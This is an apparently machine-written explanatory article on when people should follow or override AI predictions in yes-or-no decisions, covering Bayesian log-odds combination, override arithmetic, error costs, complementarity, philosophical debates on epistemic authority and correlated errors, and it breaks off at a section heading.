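# When to follow and when to override a machine prediction: people and AI in yes-or-no decisions

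## The decision, the two signals and what counts as an improvement

People in many lines of work now see a computer's prediction before they make a yes-or-no decision. Pretrial officers in the United States see a risk assessment before they set bail, managers see an automated assessment before they hire, and doctors consult software at many points in a patient's care. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, note that the person keeps the final say in all these cases. Researchers in computer science, economics, psychology and medicine study this practice as "AI-assisted decision-making". They want to know when the person should follow the prediction or go against it, and whether the two together do better than either would alone.

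### The true state, the signals and the errors

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) opens with a doctor and an algorithm each judging whether a patient has a certain disease. In this example, the true state is whether the patient has the disease, which nobody can observe when the decision is due. The prior is the probability of disease before anyone has looked at this particular patient. The doctor and the algorithm each have a signal, meaning evidence that is right more often than chance but not always. The doctor's signal comes from training, examining the patient and talking with them. The algorithm's signal comes from patterns in past records, and its output for this patient is the machine prediction.

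In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 200 have the disease, so the prior probability of disease is 20%. The algorithm flags 80% of the sick patients and 10% of the healthy ones. Working without the algorithm, the doctor flags 70% of the sick patients and 15% of the healthy ones.

| Patients | Both right | Only the algorithm right | Only the doctor right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 with the disease | 112 | 48 | 28 | 12 |
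| 800 without it | 612 | 108 | 68 | 12 |
| All 1,000 | 724 | 156 | 96 | 24 |

The algorithm correctly diagnoses 880 of the 1,000 patients and the doctor 820, so their accuracies are 88% and 82%. Those figures don't show how many errors of each kind they make. The algorithm makes 40 false negatives (a "no" for a sick patient) and 80 false positives (a "yes" for a healthy one), and the doctor makes 60 and 120. Accuracy also depends heavily on the prior. If one patient in a thousand has the disease, a doctor who tells everyone they are healthy is right 99.9% of the time but misses every sick patient.

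The two signals in the table are conditionally independent, meaning that, given the true state, the errors of one are unrelated to the errors of the other. The doctor misses 12 of the 40 sick patients whom the algorithm misses and 48 of the 160 whom it catches, which is 30% in both cases. The doctor also wrongly flags 15% of healthy patients, whether or not the algorithm has flagged them. Real signals are often not conditionally independent. If a doctor and an algorithm use the same X-ray, the same shadow may mislead both.

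Many algorithms output a probability instead of a flag. These probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the event occurs, so that about 30 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the disease. A calibrated prediction can still be useless. An algorithm that gave all 1,000 patients the prior risk of 20% would be perfectly calibrated, but the doctor would learn nothing new from it.

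Much of the theory uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because conditionally independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. The prior of 20% is −1.39 in log-odds. A flag from the algorithm adds 2.08 and a "yes" from the doctor adds 1.54. The total is 2.23, or a probability of about 90%. This matches the table, where both answer "yes" for 124 patients, of whom 112 are sick. Combining the two signals can matter a great deal when a disease is rare. Amin and colleagues consider a disease that affects 0.1% of people, with a doctor and an AI that each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. A single flag leaves the probability of disease at 6.5%, probably too low to start treatment, while two flags raise it to 83.1%.

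### Five ways to arrange the decision

The doctor can decide alone, the algorithm can decide alone (full automation), or the doctor can see the machine prediction and then decide. The third arrangement is by far the most studied. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) gathered systems from experiments, and over 95% of them used this arrangement. These designs differ in when the doctor sees the prediction. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) call a design sequential if the doctor commits to a judgment first and may revise it after seeing the prediction. In the concurrent version, the doctor sees the prediction from the start. The sequential version lets researchers see what the advice changed, but people may anchor on their first guess.

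A formula can also combine the two judgments without the doctor ever seeing the prediction. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares advice with a similar rule, in which a second person breaks the tie whenever the first person and the AI disagree. Across ten datasets, the AI was right in 77% of cases, but when people's first choice contradicted a correct AI judgment, they switched after seeing the advice only 34% of the time. The independent tie-breakers tended to confirm the AI's correct judgments. They rejected only 47% of its incorrect ones, compared with 80% for people who received advice, but the rule still did better overall because the AI was usually right.

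The remaining arrangement is selective automation, in which the algorithm decides some cases alone and people decide the rest. McLaughlin and Spiess call this triage.

A formula that returns "yes" only when both the doctor and the algorithm do gets 900 of the 1,000 patients right. Selective automation also gets 900 right if the algorithm alone clears the 760 patients it does not flag and the doctor judges the other 240. There is no single figure for the advised doctor, because the result depends on which party the doctor backs in the 252 cases where the two disagree. It could be anything from 724 right, if the doctor always backs the wrong party, to 976, if the doctor always backs the right one. McLaughlin and Spiess similarly divide the value of a recommendation system into two parts: what would happen if people followed every recommendation and decided the remaining cases as they do unaided,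 and the gain or loss from departing from that.

### Better than the person, or better than both

Complementarity means that the joint decision is right more often, or has a lower loss, than the better of the two parties alone. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) requires the team's loss to be lower than both the person's and the AI's on the same set of cases. The formula that gets 900 patients right meets this condition, beating the algorithm by two percentage points. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes a widely used version in which the "better" party is the one with the lower loss averaged over all types of case. A party that is worse on average may still be better on some types of case, and the joint decision can improve on the better party by relying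 on the other for those cases.

The opposite of complementarity is substitution, where the best available arrangement uses only one party's signal. This can happen even when the doctor's opinion carries some evidence about the disease, if that evidence is never strong enough to reverse the algorithm's prediction. Suppose the doctor raised a false alarm over half of the healthy patients instead of 15%. Of the patients whom the algorithm flags and this doctor would clear, 48 would be sick and 40 healthy, so siding with the doctor would add more errors than it removed. Siding with the doctor on the patients whom the algorithm does not flag would be far worse.

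People often mistake a weaker result for complementarity: a person does better with advice than without it. Vaccaro and colleagues call a gain over the person alone "augmentation" and a gain over both the person alone and the AI alone "synergy". They illustrate the difference with an experiment that used the same design on several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. The advice raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but they were still 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. In classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%, which was better than either alone.

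When the machine is more accurate than the person, an improvement over the unaided person shows very little about how well the two decide together. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, note that people could achieve it by always following the advice, which leaves open why a person should take part at all, apart from legal and ethical reasons. Earlier research on explanations had this weakness. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) observes that studies had found teams improved when the AI explained its suggestions, but only where the AI alone beat the best team. The comparison with the unaided person is still useful where the law or safety concerns rule out automation, because a hospital must then choose between doctors with advice and doctors without it.

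Steyvers and Kumar separate two possible causes of a failure to beat both parties. The signals may have left no room for improvement, or the person may have used them badly. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, provide two reference points for measuring this distinction. The baseline is the better of always following the person and always following the AI. The benchmark is what an ideally rational decision maker would achieve with the same information. If that information is only the two yes-or-no answers in the table, the baseline is 880 and the benchmark is 900. A real doctor who scored 885 would have achieved a quarter of the possible gain. Reaching 976 would require further evidence about which party is right in each disagreement.

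### Counting overrides

To defer is to decide as the machine predicts, whatever one's own signal, and to override is to decide against the prediction. Let r be the share of all cases in which the doctor overrides, and h the share of those overrides that are correct. Because there are only two possible answers, an override and the prediction it replaces cannot both be right or both be wrong. Each correct override therefore removes one error and each wrong override creates one. Correct overrides add rh to accuracy and wrong ones subtract r(1 − h), so the change relative to always following the machine is

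rh − r(1 − h) = r(2h − 1).

The break-even point is h = 1/2, whatever the machine's accuracy. A doctor who overrides the algorithm for 100 of 1,000 patients and is right about 45 of them corrects 45 errors and introduces 55, so the total rises by 10 and accuracy falls by one percentage point. Schoeffer and colleagues show that accuracy can vary widely at the same override rate. If a machine is right in 7 of 10 cases and a person overrides 3 of the 10, final accuracy is 100%, 80%, 60% or 40%, depending on whether three, two, one or none of the overrides are correct.

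The formula works only for questions with two possible answers. When there are more, an override can replace one wrong answer with another, so the analyst has to count corrected and introduced errors separately. Ma and Zhang (2026) do this in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, where AI models override one another on competition mathematics. At some settings, stronger models raised the weakest model's accuracy, but the pair was still less accurate than the stronger model alone, so whether this counts as an improvement depends on which model is the baseline.

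A person's overall accuracy is a poor guide to h. The doctor in the table is right about 82% of all patients, but about only 96 (38%) of the 252 on whom the doctor and the algorithm disagree. Overriding the algorithm at every disagreement would lower accuracy to the doctor's own 82%. Whether overriding helps depends on the type of disagreement. The algorithm flags 116 patients whom the doctor considers healthy, and the doctor is right about 68 of them (59%). Overriding the algorithm for these patients raises accuracy by two percentage points. The doctor suspects disease in 136 patients whom the algorithm does not flag, and is right about 28 of them (21%). Overriding the algorithm for them lowers accuracy by eight points.

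How often a doctor overrides the AI is therefore a poor guide to whether the overrides help. If the doctor overrode a random 116 of the 252 disagreements, accuracy would fall by nearly three points instead of rising by two. For this reason, Guo and colleagues split the shortfall from their benchmark into two losses, one from following the AI too often or too rarely and one from following it in the wrong cases.

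A high enough override rate is sufficient to show that a person is less accurate than the machine. Correct overrides cannot outnumber the machine's errors, so if the machine errs in a share e of cases, anyone who overrides it in more than 2e of cases must be less accurate than the machine. Schoeffer and colleagues derive this limit, which is 60% of cases for a machine with 70% accuracy and 20% for one with 90%. For the algorithm in the table, it is 24%. The doctor who overrides at every disagreement does so in 25.2% of cases, so we can tell without checking any diagnoses that this doctor is less accurate than the algorithm. Below the limit, the comparison also depends on h, which is known only once the true states are known.

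If the machine is more accurate than the doctor, an h above one half is enough for complementarity. If the doctor is more accurate, the gain r(2h − 1) must also exceed the doctor's lead over the machine.

### When one error costs more than the other

So far a missed disease and a false alarm have counted the same. McLaughlin and Spiess give the standard correction, using the example of a hiring decision. "Yes" is the less harmful answer on average when the probability that it is right is at least the harm of a false positive divided by the sum of the harms of the two errors. If both errors are equally harmful, this threshold is one half. If a false negative is five times as harmful as a false positive, it is 1/6, or about 17%.

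As false negatives become worse relative to false positives, the share of overrides that must be correct to break even falls for changing the machine's "no" to "yes" and rises for changing "yes" to "no". Changing a "no" to "yes" avoids a false negative when it is correct and creates a false positive when it is wrong. If a false negative is five times as bad as a false positive, these overrides help overall when more than 17% of them are correct. Changing a "yes" to "no" risks the worse error, so more than 83% must be correct.

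This reverses the earlier advice for the doctor in the table. Clearing flagged patients is no longer worthwhile, even though 59% of those overrides are correct, while treating unflagged patients whom the doctor suspects of disease now is, even though only 21% are correct. If a false positive counts as one unit of weighted error and a false negative as five, the algorithm alone totals 280 units and the doctor alone 420. Clearing flagged patients raises accuracy from 88% to 90% but increases the algorithm's total to 452. Treating the suspected patients lowers accuracy to 80% but reduces the total to 248, so the pair achieves complementarity in weighted error while being eight percentage points less accurate than the algorithm.

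## Theory: what an ideal decision maker does with two independent signals

In the previous section's example, the doctor and the algorithm were right most often when the doctor treated only patients whom both suspected of disease. When a missed disease counted five times as much as a false alarm, a "yes" from either was enough to justify treatment. Both policies follow from one rule of probability theory, which assumes an ideal decision maker who knows the prior, both parties' error rates and the harm of each error, and whose own signal is conditionally independent of the machine's. No real doctor knows all this, but the rule shows how much two signals can achieve together.

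### Adding up the evidence

The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. By Bayes' rule, a new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence would be if the true answer were "yes", divided by how probable it would be if the true answer were "no". The algorithm flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of disease by eight. If the signals are conditionally independent, the decision maker can multiply by both ratios, one after the other. On the logarithmic scale the multiplication becomes addition:

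log-odds of "yes" = prior log-odds + person's evidence + machine's evidence.

The harms of the two errors determine how high this sum has to be. Let F be the harm of a false positive and M the harm of a false negative, or miss. The previous section put the threshold for the probability of "yes" at F/(F + M). In odds this is F/M, so the sum must reach ln(F/M). This threshold is zero when the errors are equally harmful and negative when misses are worse.

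For the doctor and the algorithm, with a prior of 20%, the four combinations of answers give these sums:

| Algorithm | Doctor | Prior + algorithm + doctor | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | −1.39 + 2.08 + 1.54 = 2.23 | 90% |
| Yes | No | −1.39 + 2.08 − 1.04 = −0.35 | 41% |
| No | Yes | −1.39 − 1.50 + 1.54 = −1.35 | 21% |
| No | No | −1.39 − 1.50 − 1.04 = −3.93 | 2% |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the threshold is zero and only the first row reaches it. If a miss is five times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is −1.61 and the first three rows reach it. If a miss is twice as harmful, the threshold is −0.69 and only the two rows in which the algorithm flags the patient reach it, so the doctor's opinion makes no difference. This is true whenever a miss is between about 1.4 and 3.9 times as harmful as a false alarm. The same pair of signals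 can therefore produce either complementarity or substitution, depending on how harmful a miss is relative to a false alarm.

When a machine outputs a calibrated probability, that probability already includes the prior, so adding the prior again would count it twice. The decision maker should convert the probability to log-odds and add only their own evidence. Suppose the algorithm gives a patient a 30% risk and the doctor, judging independently, suspects disease. If the doctor's suspicion has a likelihood ratio of 4.67, it raises the odds from 3:7 to 2:1, a probability of 67%.

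### Votes of unequal accuracy

The arithmetic is simpler for a party that is equally accurate whether the true answer is "yes" or "no". If it is right with probability q, its "yes" adds ln(q/(1 − q)) to the sum and its "no" subtracts the same amount. The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that these are the best weights for independent votes on a yes-or-no question, however large the group. The weight is 0.41 for an accuracy of 60%, 1.10 for 75%, 1.39 for 80%, 2.20 for 90% and 2.94 for 95%. In a group of three, two members who are each 70% accurate should therefore outvote a third who is 80% accurate, but not one who is 90% accurate.

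With only two voters, an even prior and equally harmful errors, the vote with the larger weight decides every disagreement. The more accurate voter has the larger weight, so the ideal decision maker always follows it, and the other voter adds nothing. This is the basic case of substitution. For example, a person who is 75% or even 79% accurate cannot improve on a machine that is 80% accurate.

The less accurate party's answer does change how confident the decision maker should be. When the 75% person agrees with the 80% machine, their shared answer is 92% likely to be right. When they disagree, the machine is still 57% likely to be right, so the decision maker should still follow it. The drop in confidence would matter only if the decision maker had a further option, such as ordering another test.

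### A prior or error costs that favour one answer

A prior that favours one answer acts as a third vote. If the true answer is "no" in 60% of cases, the prior adds the same weight to the sum as a "no" vote from someone who is right 60% of the time. It can combine with the person's vote to outvote the machine, or with the machine's vote to outvote the person.

Lagziel and Tsodikovich (2024), in *Working with AI*, derive the best strategy for a decision maker in this position. They assume that each party is at least as accurate as the prior. Their main interest is in people who gain or lose by contradicting the machine, which a later section takes up. With neutral stakes, where only the correctness of the decision matters, one of three strategies is best:

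| Strategy | Best when the person's weight is | Person's accuracy, if the prior is 60% and the machine is 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the machine | below the machine's weight minus the prior's | below 72.7% |
| Take the likelier answer when the two disagree | between the two limits | 72.7% to 85.7% |
| Follow oneself | above the machine's weight plus the prior's | above 85.7% |

Suppose the person, like the machine, is 80% accurate. Both are right in 64% of cases, and exactly one is right in 32%. Siding with the prior when they disagree gives the right answer in 60% of those disagreements, which brings the total to 83.2%. The gain is largest when the two parties are equally accurate. If the person is 75% accurate, the mixed strategy is right in 81% of cases, and at either end of the range it only matches the better party. A stronger prior helps more. If it were 80% instead of 60%,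 the two 80% accurate parties would reach 89.6%.

The mixed strategy also saves work. When the machine predicts the likelier answer, the decision maker accepts it regardless of their own signal, so they need to examine only the cases where the machine predicts the rarer answer, which are 44% of all cases in the example. Lagziel and Tsodikovich compare this to two-step screening, in which the machine looks for anomalies and the person checks the ones it finds.

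If one kind of error is more harmful than the other, the threshold moves away from zero, just as it does with an uneven prior. The two effects can cancel out. A 20% prior probability of disease favours "no" by 1.39, and misses that are four times as harmful as false alarms favour "yes" by 1.39. The basic case of substitution then applies again to two parties whose accuracy is the same for both answers.

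### Confidence that varies from case to case

When the prior is even and the costs are equal, a person can still contribute if the machine's confidence varies between cases. Suppose a calibrated machine has 95% confidence in half of its answers and 60% in the other half, so it is right 77.5% of the time overall. An independent person is right 75% of the time in both halves. If the machine displays only "yes" or "no", the person should always defer, which leaves accuracy at 77.5%. If it also displays its confidence, the person should defer to the 95% answers, which have a weight of 2.94 against the person's 1.10, and use their own judgment in place of the 60% answers, which have a weight of 0.41. Accuracy is then the average of 95% and 75%, or 85%. Letting the machine decide the 95% cases alone and giving the person the rest would give the same accuracy.

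Differences in the person's own confidence can be just as useful. For example, a machine might be 80% accurate in every case, while a person is 90% accurate in half of the cases and 60% accurate in the other half. The person is right 75% of the time overall, so they can't improve on the machine if they can't tell the two kinds of case apart. If they can, they should override the machine in the cases where they are 90% accurate and defer to it in the rest, which raises joint accuracy to 85%.

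These gains depend on the person staying accurate when the machine's prediction is uncertain. In the first example, the prediction is uncertain in half the cases, and the person is still 75% accurate on them. If those cases were hard for people too, and the person's accuracy on them fell to 60% or below, the gain would disappear.

### Rare events

The third source of gain is a prior so extreme that neither party alone can justify a "yes". In the rare-disease example from Amin and colleagues, one flag raises the probability of disease from 0.1% to only 6.5%, but two raise it to 83.1%. In log-odds, the prior is −6.91 and each flag adds 4.25, which gives −2.66 after one flag and 1.59 after two. If the second party examines the patient and raises no flag, the probability falls from 6.5% to 2.1%.

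In a population of a million, 1,000 people have this disease. Each party alone would flag 700 of them (70%) and 9,990 healthy people (1%). If the two errors are equally harmful, treating everyone whom one party flags is far worse than treating nobody, because it causes 10,290 errors rather than 1,000. Treating only the people whom both parties flag reaches 490 sick people and about 100 healthy ones, which leaves about 610 errors.

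Amin and colleagues define the value of a signal as how much its best use reduces expected loss. By this measure, each signal here has no value on its own, but the two together prevent 390 errors per million people. They prove that the value a machine's prediction adds to a person's evidence can be any multiple, from zero upwards, of the prediction's value on its own. A hospital therefore cannot choose an algorithm to advise its doctors by comparing how well each algorithm diagnoses patients without a doctor. An ideal decision maker never loses by seeing a prediction, however weak, because they can always ignore it.

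### A theorem about the better prediction in each case

All of these examples compare the joint decision with the party that is better on average. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* uses a stricter benchmark. It takes the better of the two predictions in each case, which only someone who knew the true answer could identify, and averages the results. Against this benchmark, a large class of rules can never achieve complementarity on yes-or-no questions.

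The theorem covers rules that combine two probabilities into one that lies between them, as any kind of averaging does. It also requires that giving the true answer more probability never increases the loss, which is true of standard measures such as squared error. The better prediction is the higher probability of "yes" if the true answer is "yes", and the lower one if it is "no". A probability between the two cannot beat the better prediction in any single case, so it cannot do so on average.

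Averaging can still beat both parties in the usual sense of having a lower mean error than either. Suppose the true answer is "yes" in two cases. The machine gives "yes" a probability of 90% in the first case and 50% in the second, while the person gives 50% and then 90%. Each has a mean squared error of 0.13. The average of their probabilities is 70% in both cases, which has a mean squared error of 0.09. The average fails the stricter test of beating the better prediction in each case, because that prediction is 90%, with a squared error of 0.01.

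A companion theorem in the same paper covers rules that pick one party's answer in each case. Its benchmark is the number of correct answers from always picking the party that is right, which no such rule can exceed. For the doctor and the algorithm, that is 976 correct diagnoses, well above the 900 that their two answers alone allow. The paper accepts both this benchmark and the comparison on average as legitimate, and recommends the stricter case-by-case benchmark where individual errors matter, as in diagnosis. But a hospital choosing between the doctor, the algorithm and the two together cannot always use whichever is right, so the comparison on average is the relevant one, and the theorem does not rule out a gain there.

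The theorem exposes a weakness of averaging, which ignores how two independent sources corroborate each other. With an even prior, adding the log-odds of independent probabilities of 80% and 70% gives a probability of about 90%, which is higher than either. The theorem therefore does not cover this log-odds rule. Nor does it cover a rule that the paper suggests, which averages the two log-odds and multiplies the result by a factor greater than one. With equal weights and a factor of two, that rule is the sum of the log-odds. In the paper's simulations, such amplification sometimes beat even the strict benchmark. It could also increase the loss, because the loss measure has no upper limit and a few confident errors could outweigh many small improvements.

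### People who know what an error costs

So far we have assumed that the decision maker knows from the start how harmful each error is. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, treat working this out as a separate task, which they call judgment. In their model, the machine predicts the state of the world and the person works out what each action would be worth in that state. In their example, a bank must approve or refuse a card payment. The decision is obvious if the bank is certain whether the payment is fraudulent. Otherwise, it also needs to know how harmful it is to refuse an honest customer and how harmful it is to approve a fraud.

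In a small version of the model, a machine's prediction is useful only when combined with a person's knowledge of the payoffs. A safe action always yields 6. A risky action yields either 10 or 0 in each of two equally likely states, and for each state the two payoffs are equally likely. A machine that identifies the state doesn't help by itself, because the risky action still yields only 5 on average and the decision maker stays with the safe one. A person who knows the payoffs but not the state takes the risky action only if it yields 10 in both states, and averages 7. With both kinds of knowledge the average is 8, so the prediction adds one unit when the person knows the payoffs.

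Working out payoffs takes time, and a prediction saves some of that time by letting the person concentrate on the state the machine has identified. Agrawal and colleagues prove that prediction and judgment are complements when judgment is so slow that a person without a prediction would assess at most one state. If judgment is fast enough that the person would also assess the second state, prediction and judgment become substitutes, which means that better judgment reduces the value of the prediction.

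In the log-odds rule, the payoffs set the threshold. A doctor who has no evidence about the disease beyond the algorithm's can still improve the decision by knowing that a particular patient would tolerate the treatment badly. To use that knowledge, the doctor needs the algorithm's probability, because a bare "yes" already reflects someone else's threshold. Accuracy measures don't capture this improvement because they count both kinds of error equally. If the harms are the same for all patients, the hospital can set the threshold once and let the algorithm apply it, so the need to weigh payoffs does not by itself justify involving a person in every case. Agrawal and colleagues assume, but do not try to prove, that only people can supply the payoffs.

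### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Philosophers have a closely related dispute about how to respond to someone who knows better. Joseph Raz argued in political philosophy that an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons, and Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) says she aims to defend belief on authority against the modern assumption that the self is the ultimate authority over itself. People can remember the reasons they have replaced without weighing them against the authority's verdict. In her example, a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it may still be in a hurry, but does not weigh the hurry against the law.

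Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, calls the main argument for replacement the track record argument. Raz imagines a person who forms an opinion first and then, in any disagreement, gives the authority's view some extra weight. In the disagreements where that weight changes the person's answer, they become as reliable as the authority. In the rest, they keep their own answer and their own higher error rate, so they would do better to follow the authority every time. Zagzebski compares people with rats. If a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one otherwise, rats always bet on green and are right 75% of the time. People bet on green in about 75% of trials, so they are right only 62.5% of the time if their bets are unrelated to the flashes.

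Raz is right about the basic case of substitution, and the model strengthens his argument. If the person is 70% accurate and the authority 80%, the person is right in only 37% of their disagreements, so overriding the authority in a random share of them lowers accuracy. But Raz adds the condition that "there is no other relevant information available". That excludes an uneven prior, errors of unequal seriousness and varying confidence, which made the second signal useful in the examples above.

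Lackey objects that the argument would show at most that people should always follow the authority. They could do so while still weighing the evidence, if the authority's word were always strong enough to outweigh everything else. Under the log-odds rule, weighing the evidence leads to the same decisions as always following the machine exactly when the person's evidence is never strong enough to carry the sum across the threshold against the machine. With a prior of 60% and a machine that is 80% accurate, this is true of anyone whose accuracy is below 72.7%.

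She also proposes policies that would beat always deferring, such as following the authority except when one is certain that it is wrong. This is the case of varying confidence, and it works only if that certainty is reliable. With an even prior and both kinds of error equally bad, overriding an 80% accurate machine helps only if the person is more than 80% accurate when they feel certain.

Replacement can go wrong even when the person and the machine agree. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) argues that the view has trouble with people who already share the authority's belief, and with beliefs that come in degrees. For example, suppose the doctor and the AI both flag a patient for the rare disease. A doctor who replaces their own evidence with the AI's flag puts the probability of disease at 6.5% and probably withholds treatment, while a doctor who combines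 the two puts it at 83.1%.

Another objection to replacing one's own judgment with an expert's is that the expert's verdict may be outrageous. Zagzebski imagines a physician who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. She replies that patients trust their belief in the physician less than their belief that this is too many pills, so the physician loses the status of an authority. Lackey thinks a patient who rejects the advice on such grounds is already weighing evidence. *Preemptive Authority* defends replacement differently, arguing that some outrageous expert judgments are true, so outrageousness alone is no reason to reject one.

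The model supports the critics on this point, because a surprising verdict has a low prior probability, which an ideal decision maker must take into account. If a machine is 99% accurate for sick and healthy people alike and the disease affects one person in a thousand, only 9% of the people it flags are sick. Strong enough evidence can still overcome a low prior. A second, independent flag of the same quality would raise the probability to 91%.

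Leonard (2025), in *Authoritative Testimony, Preemptive Reasons, and Opinionated Apprentices*, describes the replacement view as holding that authorities differ in kind from other sources, whereas in the model they differ only in weight. An ideal decision maker weighs all the sources, which amounts to replacement when one source's weight is large enough.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, similarly argues that users should defer by default to an AI system that has proved more reliable than they are. He says they should withhold or reconsider that deference when the question lies outside the domain in which the system was validated, the system shows bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. A doctor can use these conditions to decide when to reconsider a prediction, but they don't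 specify how much weight to give a new reason. A fact missing from the algorithm's data may still be too weak to reverse its prediction.

People who weigh evidence badly may still do better to replace their own judgment than to weigh it against another. Lackey grants the appeal of this idea with the example of someone who is poor at recognising sexism and has a colleague who is excellent at it. If this person weighs the colleague's opinion against their own, the weighing may be sexist. Real decision makers can therefore do worse by weighing than by replacing, although ideal ones never do. However, Lange notes that experts who always defer may gradually lose the skill they need to notice that the machine is wrong.

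## Theory: signals that share evidence or share errors

Suppose half of a group of patients have a disease, and a doctor and a machine each diagnose 80% of the group correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so when they agree they are right 94.1% of the time. If they instead read the same X-ray and are both wrong in 16% of cases, then both are right in 76%, and when they agree they are right 82.6% of the time, barely more often than the doctor alone.

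A doctor who assumed that the machine's errors were unrelated to their own would still be 94.1% confident. Economists use the term correlation neglect for the mistake of treating two sources as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the mistake doesn't change the decision, because either level of confidence justifies treatment. If a false alarm is ten times as harmful as a miss, treatment is justified only when the probability of disease is at least 10/11, or 91%. A doctor without the machine is never that confident and treats nobody, while a doctor who sees the machine's prediction and assumes independence treats every patient flagged by both the doctor and the machine. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients, assuming shared errors are equally common among the sick and the healthy.

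| Policy | Sick patients missed | Healthy patients treated | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Treat if both flag, errors unrelated | 180 | 20 | 380 |
| Treat if both flag, errors often shared | 120 | 80 | 920 |

The machine is 80% accurate in both versions. Its prediction reduces the harm by about a quarter if its errors are unrelated to the doctor's, but nearly doubles the harm if the errors are related and the doctor doesn't notice.

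### What a second signal is worth

A signal's marginal value to someone who already has another signal is how much it reduces their expected loss when used in the best way. In the table, the machine's marginal value to the doctor is 120 weighted errors if their errors are unrelated. If their errors are often shared, the marginal value is zero, because a doctor who knew that would still treat nobody.

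Two signals are informational complements if each is worth more to someone who has the other, and informational substitutes if each is worth less. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) gives examples of both for a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. A barometer and a cloudy sky are substitutes, because someone who has seen one learns less from the other. Temperature and dew point are complements, because neither predicts rain well on its own, but rain is likely when the two are close together.

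These terms differ from complementarity and substitution, which compare the joint decision with the better party's decision alone. The doctor and algorithm from the first section, whose errors are unrelated, show the difference. The values below are weighted errors avoided per 1,000 patients, compared with the best policy that uses neither signal.

| Harm of the two errors | Algorithm alone | Doctor alone | Both |
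|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm twice as harmful as a miss | 0 | 0 | 88 |
| Equally harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Miss five times as harmful as a false alarm | 520 | 380 | 552 |

The same two signals are complements when false alarms are twice as harmful as misses, and substitutes when misses are five times as harmful as false alarms. When the errors are equally harmful, the two signals together are worth the sum of their separate values. The pair still achieves complementarity in all three cases, because both signals together are worth more than the better one alone.

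*When are signals complements or substitutes?* (Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer, 2013) uses a stricter definition. Two signals are complements only if each becomes more valuable in every decision problem once the other is available, and substitutes only if each becomes less valuable in every one. By that standard the doctor and the algorithm are neither. Chen and Waggoner define the terms for one decision problem at a time. They also asked whether any non-trivial signals are substitutes in every decision problem, and their answer was largely no. A hospital therefore can't establish once and for all that an algorithm complements its doctors, because whether it does may change with the treatment.

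Dependence between two signals can sometimes help. The following example illustrates a construction from one of the proofs by Amin and colleagues. Suppose a machine must say whether a tumour is on the left side, and a clerk has loaded half of the scans the wrong way round. The machine is right on 90% of the correctly loaded scans and 10% of the mirrored ones, so it is right half the time overall. A technician who knows only which scans are mirrored can't tell which side a tumour is on. But this knowledge predicts the machine's errors, so if the technician reverses the machine's answers on the mirrored scans, the two together are right 90% of the time.

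### Why a more accurate machine can add less

In the earlier example, the doctor is 80% accurate and false alarms are ten times as harmful as misses, so treatment requires odds of disease above 10 to 1. The hospital can buy a machine that is 75% accurate and makes errors unrelated to the doctor's, or one that is 85% accurate but errs together with the doctor in 13% of cases. When the doctor and the 75% machine both flag a patient, the odds of disease are 12 to 1, and treating these patients reduces the weighted errors from 500 to 450. When the doctor and the 85% machine both flag a patient, the odds are only 6 to 1. No combination of their answers justifies treatment, so the more accurate machine doesn't improve the doctor's decisions.

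*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) develops a way to measure what a signal could add to decisions that people have already made. The method assumes that any information people use will show up in their decisions. It estimates how well an ideal decision maker could do knowing only those decisions, then how well they could do knowing the signal too. The difference is the signal's marginal value.

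They tested this measure by asking 421 people to estimate house prices before and after seeing a prediction from one of two models. Both models used four features that participants could interpret, and one also used two features whose meaning the researchers hid from participants. Added noise lowered the six-feature model's accuracy to about that of the four-feature model, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. For an ideal user who already had the participants' estimates, the six-feature model's predictions would have reduced error by 4.6 percentage points and the four-feature model's by 2.0. The participants' own errors fell by 6.2 points with the six-feature model and 6.0 with the four-feature model, so the measure ranked the models correctly, but people gained little of the extra benefit the six-feature model offered.

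The same researchers applied the measure to data from an experiment in which people judged whether videos were genuine or fake. The model's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's unaided judgments contained about 15%. The judgments people made after seeing the predictions contained only about 30%, so people failed to use much of the predictions' value.

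### Separating new evidence from old

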